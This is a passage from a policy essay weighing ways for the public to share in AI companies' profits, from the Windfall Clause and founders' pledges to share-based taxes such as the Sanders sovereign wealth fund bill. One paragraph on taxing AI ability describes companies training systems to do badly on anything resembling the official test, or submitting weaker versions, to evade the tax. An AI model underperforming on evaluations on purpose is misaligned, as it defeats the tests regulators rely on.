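According to the essay, no company was known in 2023 to have signed a Windfall Clause and set up a binding trust, and no leading AI company appears to have done so since. Furendal doubts that such voluntary promises will hold. The history of OpenAI's cap supports this doubt, although a contract with an independent recipient would be harder to undo. The lack of signatures may be the bigger problem, because the labs most likely to earn a windfall now have the most to lose by signing.

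Individuals have promised more than companies have. The Giving Pledge, which Bill and Melinda Gates started with Warren Buffett, asks billionaires to give away more than half their wealth but doesn't legally bind them. The Founders Pledge legally binds technology entrepreneurs to give away a percentage, which they choose, of what they make from selling their shares. The 80% pledges by Anthropic's founders are much larger than either requires, but they aren't legally binding. Some of the company's employees have also pledged shares, and Anthropic has promised to match their gifts. If it issues new shares to do this, the other shareholders pay part of the cost, which makes a matched pledge a little like a Windfall Clause.

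At the offering price, the founders held about 9% of Anthropic, so their pledges cover roughly 7% of the company. Anthropic's proposed fund would add 5%, for a total of about 12%. Under the 2020 schedule, a company would have to earn around 2.5% of gross world product, or $3 trillion a year, before it owed a larger share of its profit under the clause. Below that level of profit, these promises are worth more to charity than the clause would be, provided the founders keep them. The founders also choose the causes themselves, so the essay's concern about powerful executives applies to their pledges too.

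The Windfall Trust, an organization that shares its name with the 2020 sketch, now argues for a compulsory version. Its *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes that countries jointly tax the most profitable multinational companies at a higher rate than ordinary businesses. It justifies the tax partly as fair compensation for public investment, collective knowledge and digital infrastructure, which makes the payment a debt. One reply in the discussion of Bostrom's investment model suggests a similar tax, an extra 10 percentage points on incomes or capital gains above $1 trillion or 1% of GDP.

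These proposals require agreement among governments rather than a company's consent. The Windfall Trust wants to build on the existing agreement on a 15% global minimum tax, but that agreement is going ahead without applying to American multinationals.

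## Taking the public's part in shares or taxes

A single government can act without a treaty or waiting for companies to volunteer. It can tax AI companies' profits every year, or take some of their shares once and keep whatever those shares earn.

### Paying a tax in shares

Imagine a company with 100 shares, half of which the law awards to the public. Issuing 50 new shares wouldn't be enough, because the public would then own 50 out of 150, or a third. As American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains, the company has to issue 100 new shares, so that the public owns 100 out of 200. No shareholder gives up a share, but each old share is now a claim on half as much. To give the public a fraction f of the company, the number of new shares for every 100 old ones is

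100 × f ÷ (1 − f)

A 5% stake therefore takes about 5.3 new shares.

A profits tax brings in cash, but only in years when a company reports a profit. Shares have value as soon as investors expect future profits, so if the public's part is taken in shares, a company can't delay it by reinvesting everything it earns. Shares can also carry voting rights.

The two taxes also fall on different income. In the hypothetical year described at the start, AI companies earned $100 billion in normal returns and $200 billion in excess profit. Ignoring other taxes, a public fund with half the shares would have a claim to $150 billion, including $50 billion of the normal return that investors needed. A 75% tax on excess profit would also raise $150 billion but leave the normal return untouched, if the tax office could distinguish excess profit from normal returns.

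### The Sanders bill

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on June 18, 2026. It covers companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centers, AI chips and other computing equipment, advanced robotics, or models trained with a very large amount of computing. Each company would issue enough new shares to give the Treasury a 50% stake. Whenever it later issued shares to anyone else, including its staff, it would have to issue an equal number to the Treasury. Companies that also run other businesses would have 90 days to separate those from their AI business.

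The shares would go into a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. Seven commissioners would run it. The president would choose them from lists that congressional leaders submit, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. The commissioners would vote the fund's shares and put representatives on each company's board, with instructions to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and solvency, even at the other shareholders' expense.

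The fund would receive each class of stock in proportion, so it would hold half the votes as well as half the money. The Anthropic founders' share of the votes would fall from 50.1% to about 25%. With half the votes, the fund could block a decision but not force one through alone. But private shareholders seldom all vote the same way, so the fund would usually need only a few of them to win a vote.

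In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders estimates that a 5% yearly dividend from the fund could pay everyone in America more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 each for 340 million people. But little of that money would come from the AI labs. The People's Policy Project, a left-wing think tank, values the public's half of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI business at over $1 trillion, which would pay about $150 each at the same rate. Chip and cloud companies must make up most of the rest.

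The source of the cash is also unclear. Reuven Avi-Yonah, a tax law professor, points out in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* that AI companies don't usually pay dividends. To pay the fund $350 billion in dividends on its 50% stake, the companies would have to pay their other shareholders $350 billion too. The fund could sell shares instead, but selling 5% of its holding every year would reduce its stake to about 30% in a decade. The bill doesn't require any sales, and Congress would still have to approve each year's spending, which could go to health care, education or housing rather than checks.

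Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. In mid-August, BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) listed one sponsor and no action since the day Sanders introduced the bill, when the Senate sent it to the Finance Committee. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the session ends in early January 2027, Sanders will have to reintroduce it.

### Whether the public contributed half

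The bill describes AI as a public resource that gets its value from "humanity's collective intelligence". If that explained all of AI's value, the public should own everything, and Sanders doesn't show how he arrived at 50%. The number makes more sense as a way to get control. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders says he wants the government to have equal representation on each board so that it can block harmful decisions. Even if that is a good reason to give the government half the votes, it doesn't justify giving the public half the money.

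Half is still within the range from the earlier Shapley examples, where the commons got 38% of the credit with one lab, 45% with two, and 60% when we listed data, research and infrastructure separately. But those figures are for credit for the surplus, and a share tax also takes half of the return that investors needed. The figures are also for a lab that trained on public text. A company that makes cooling equipment for chips or robot arms for factories may have used hardly any public text, but it would owe the same 50%.

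The tax also treats all investors alike, although their claims differ greatly. If it had halved Anthropic's share price of $121.04 on December 3, 2026, people who had bought at the public offering for $83 would have lost about 27% of their money, while the first investors would still have had about 235 times what they put in. Anyone who thinks reward should follow risk would want nearly the opposite result.

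Paying only Americans is even harder to justify, since the bill says that the wealth from AI "must benefit humanity". If the public's claim is 50% and Americans supplied 30% of the commons, Americans' share would be 15% of the companies, and the other 35% would belong to people abroad. Other governments could tax their own AI companies, but most countries have none worth taxing. Congress has a political reason to pay the people who elect it, but that doesn't give Americans a claim to the other 35%.

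Sanders also compares his fund with Alaska's and Norway's, which pay for public benefits out of oil money. In Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that those governments already owned or controlled the oil. His objection weakens the comparison but doesn't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether the public has a prior claim to what AI companies used.

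### Other plans for a public stake

The bill's design comes from two law professors, Bearer-Friend and Polcz, who defend it in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*. They argue that the public deserves something back for its data, that AI will harm workers who lose their jobs, and that voters should have a say in companies this important. They are right that the models would be worthless without the public's data, but the models would also be worthless without chips, so that dependence alone can't determine how large the public's share should be. A senator turned their proposal into a bill within about a year, which is more success than most academic tax plans have.

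The stated aim of OpenAI's April 2026 plan for a Public Wealth Fund is for every citizen to share in the growth, but the plan makes no such claim about who earned the money. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman had been suggesting a government stake to officials well before Sanders announced his bill. In July, The Irish Times (2026) described early talks about giving the US government 5% of OpenAI. Moon (2026) reported that Altman wanted other leading AI companies to do the same.

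At OpenAI's June valuation of $852 billion, a 5% stake is worth about $43 billion, or $125 per American. A 5% yearly payout on that would give each person about $6. That is a tiny payment for the public's contribution, but giving up the stake could still be a bargain for shareholders as a negotiating move. Losing half the company would cost them $426 billion, so the gift would pay for itself if it made that outcome about ten percentage points less likely.

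A government stake might also bring a company business. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, the economics writer Sebastian Mallaby suggests that a stake would signal to investors that OpenAI will get government contracts. After the government took 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, the commerce secretary urged other technology companies to use Intel's chips, and Intel's share price rose by almost 400%.

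President Trump's reason was openly political. He told reporters that Americans could become partners in AI companies and that "by doing that, they're going to like it better" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). The talks concerned voluntary transfers. The White House had published no details by July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), and no deal with OpenAI appears to have followed. But the government has kept buying into other industries. By December it owned stakes in 41 companies, and Trump had reportedly suggested investing in Nvidia, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

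Bearer-Friend and Polcz call the voluntary approach corruption, because companies would be giving the president something in hopes of lighter regulation. They also warn that a later administration could undo a private contract without asking the public. A law is harder to undo, although Congress can repeal one.

South Korea had a similar debate in May 2026, when Samsung and SK Hynix, which make memory chips for AI, were approaching trillion-dollar valuations. Kim Yong-beom, the presidential policy chief, proposed a "citizen dividend" from the AI industry's excess profits. 鲍, in *美国版"AI全民红利"？*, quotes him calling it a rare chance for Korea to become the first country to return such profits to its people. His argument is a political one for sharing a national windfall, though targeting excess profits also fits the view that nobody deserves economic rent. Korean shares fell by up to 5% that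 day, and officials hurried to explain that he hadn't meant a windfall tax on companies.

### Taxing what a machine can do

Mulligan, who argues that AI companies deserve little of their income, would tax them according to how capable their systems are. Economists have long wished they could tax people by ability. An income tax discourages work, whereas nobody can escape a tax on inborn talent by working less. But tax officials can't observe talent. A gifted surgeon who would rather paint can claim to be mediocre and fail any test on purpose. The height tax that Mankiw found absurd used a visible trait as a stand-in for ability.

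Mulligan thinks machines are different because we can observe their ability directly. Testers can run an AI system on thousands of tasks, restart it from the same state, and give competing systems the same questions.

A company can also make its system fail on purpose. Suppose the tax takes 20% of a company's income if its system scores 50 on the official test and 60% if it scores 90. A company with an income of $10 billion saves $4 billion by getting the lower score. It could train the system to do badly on anything that looks like the test, or submit a weak version and keep the best one for its own staff. Inspectors could test the version that customers use, and they should be suspicious if a low-scoring system sells at a high price. It would be much harder for them to detect a strong system that is only used inside the company.

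Even if the tests measured ability accurately, the tax wouldn't work as it would for people. People are born with some of their talent, but developers decide how capable to make an AI system, so taxing its ability discourages them from improving it. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast might welcome that. Like Vincent's plan, the tax would also penalize the lab with better engineers, and a developer that gives away a capable system might earn nothing from it to pay the tax with. So far, the tax is an academic proposal.

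### Taxes and takings

The Fifth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution forbids the government to take private property without just compensation. Ilya Somin argues on The Volokh Conspiracy that seizing half of a company's stock plainly violates it. Taking only part of the property is still unconstitutional, since the Supreme Court found a taking when New York required a building's owner to give up a small piece of roof for a cable box. Somin says the government can't avoid the rule by calling the seizure a tax, because it could then take over your house and describe that as a tax payable in land-use rights.

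Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that a tax doesn't have to be paid in cash. In 1929, the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to restore the oyster beds in Chesapeake Bay. They argue that shares, like shells, are ordinary articles of commerce.

The precedent resolves the complaint about paying in kind, but not the one about control, because taking a packing company's oyster shells doesn't give the government seats on its board. Somin points out that Sanders openly wants control, which makes the bill look less like an ordinary tax. A smaller, non-voting stake would probably be easier to defend in court, but it would give up one of the bill's main purposes. The Congressional Research Service says companies or their shareholders may challenge the law if Congress passes it.

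A court's answer would settle what Congress may do under today's Constitution, but not what the rules should be after AGI.

### A government that profits from AI

Data scientist Nathan Sanders and security expert Bruce Schneier share the bill's goals but worry, in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), that a government fund with a large stake in Nvidia would support chip sales as eagerly as any private investor. They say that Norway's dependence on oil companies has held back its climate policy and hasn't made the companies greener. They would rather tax data centers' energy use and pay for public AI models that compete with private ones. Switzerland has built such a model, Apertus, though it can't match the best commercial systems.

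In the hypothetical year, weaker competition raised prices, which moved $200 billion from users to the companies. A fund with half the shares would gain $100 billion from that, so its managers could report a strong year even though the public was $100 billion worse off overall. The bill requires the fund to promote competition and forbids it to coordinate rival companies. The American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce these rules when fund representatives with the same goals sit on every company's board.

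Other critics fear that the government would have too much power over AI. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, predicts in Ma's report that officials could use AI to rewrite history and watch citizens. Dean Baker, a left-leaning economist, asks why any progressive would want to give Trump more power over private companies.

Bruenig, who founded the People's Policy Project, answers both groups. He says critics describe the state as a greedy investor when they predict too little regulation, and as a clumsy planner when they predict too much. He thinks either can happen, depending on what officials want. Bruenig says Trump forced Anthropic to take its Fable model offline and put pressure on CBS, though the government owned no shares in either company. He says the most significant thing Trump had done with the government's stakes was to stop U.S. Steel from closing a plant in Illinois.

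Bruenig is right that private ownership gives companies little protection from a determined president, but holding half the votes could still add to the president's power. As a regulator, the government can order a company to withdraw a model, but as an owner it could also replace the managers and decide what the next model is for. Bruenig is also reassured by how little Trump has done with the Postal Service, the Tennessee Valley Authority and Amtrak, but a leading AI company might offer a president more power than any of them. Voters who got $1,000 a year from AI companies would also have a strong reason to oppose any rule that hurt the companies' profits.

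One compromise is what Avi-Yonah calls a golden share, a special share that carries control rights without a large claim on profits. Officials could use it to veto dangerous decisions, but the government would still need an ordinary tax to collect the public's part of the profits. A golden share also wouldn't reassure people who fear state power.

### What a share tax does to investment

Korinek and Lockwood find that a surprise tax on existing capital does relatively little damage. Their finding doesn't apply to the whole bill, because the bill also taxes new shares.

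Suppose the fund owns half of a company worth $100 billion, and the company sells $10 billion of new shares to build a data center. The fund gets an equal number of new shares for free, so it still owns half the company. The existing private owners break even only if the data center adds $20 billion to the company's value. If the company borrows the $10 billion instead, the fund bears half the cost, and the data center only has to be worth $10 billion for them to break even. The tax would therefore push companies toward debt, and would hurt young companies most because they can't easily borrow.

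The $200 million threshold also means that a startup worth $5 billion with sales of $199 million would lose half its value by making another $2 million in sales. A tax that rose gradually with size would avoid this. Exempting shares that companies sell to raise new money would also avoid it, but companies could exploit this to shrink the public's stake, as they could under the Windfall Clause.

Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* raises the further worry that the tax would fall on pension funds and retirement accounts. Most Americans would still gain overall if the estimates are right. The tax would take half of each holding, and each person's part of a $7 trillion fund would be worth about $20,600, so only people with more than about $41,000 in the affected companies would lose more than they gained. Foreign pension savers would also lose half their holding but would get nothing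 back.

### Choosing an instrument to fit the verdict

A country could tax excess profit, charge developers separately for the danger they create and hold a golden share, all at the same time, because each measure addresses a different claim.

| Instrument | Verdict it suits | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on investors' returns | Investors deserve payment for waiting and risk, but no more | The people it limits can get it raised or removed |
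| Windfall Clause | Developers deserve most of their profit, except when it becomes enormous | Likely winners have little reason to sign |
| Founders' voluntary pledges | Founders may keep their wealth and choose who benefits | Nobody can enforce the pledges |
| Tax on excess profit | People deserve what it took to get them to work and invest, and the rest is rent | Fair pay for risk can look like rent |
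| Tax on use of the commons | The public deserves a return in proportion to what its data contributed | Overlapping sources make the proportion hard to measure |
| Tax on a system's ability | Companies deserve little of what a very capable system earns | Companies can hide ability, and better engineers pay more |
| 50% tax in voting shares | The public contributed about half, and should share control | It treats early and late investors alike |
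| Small negotiated public stake | None, since its size depends on bargaining | The government may repay the gift with favors |
| Charge for danger | Developers deserve credit for good results but owe the public for the risk | Estimates of the danger differ more than a thousandfold |
| Golden share | Building AI earns money but no right to govern | Officials can misuse the veto |
| Equal payments to everyone alive | Everyone inherited the same knowledge, whatever they contributed | No single government can collect the money |
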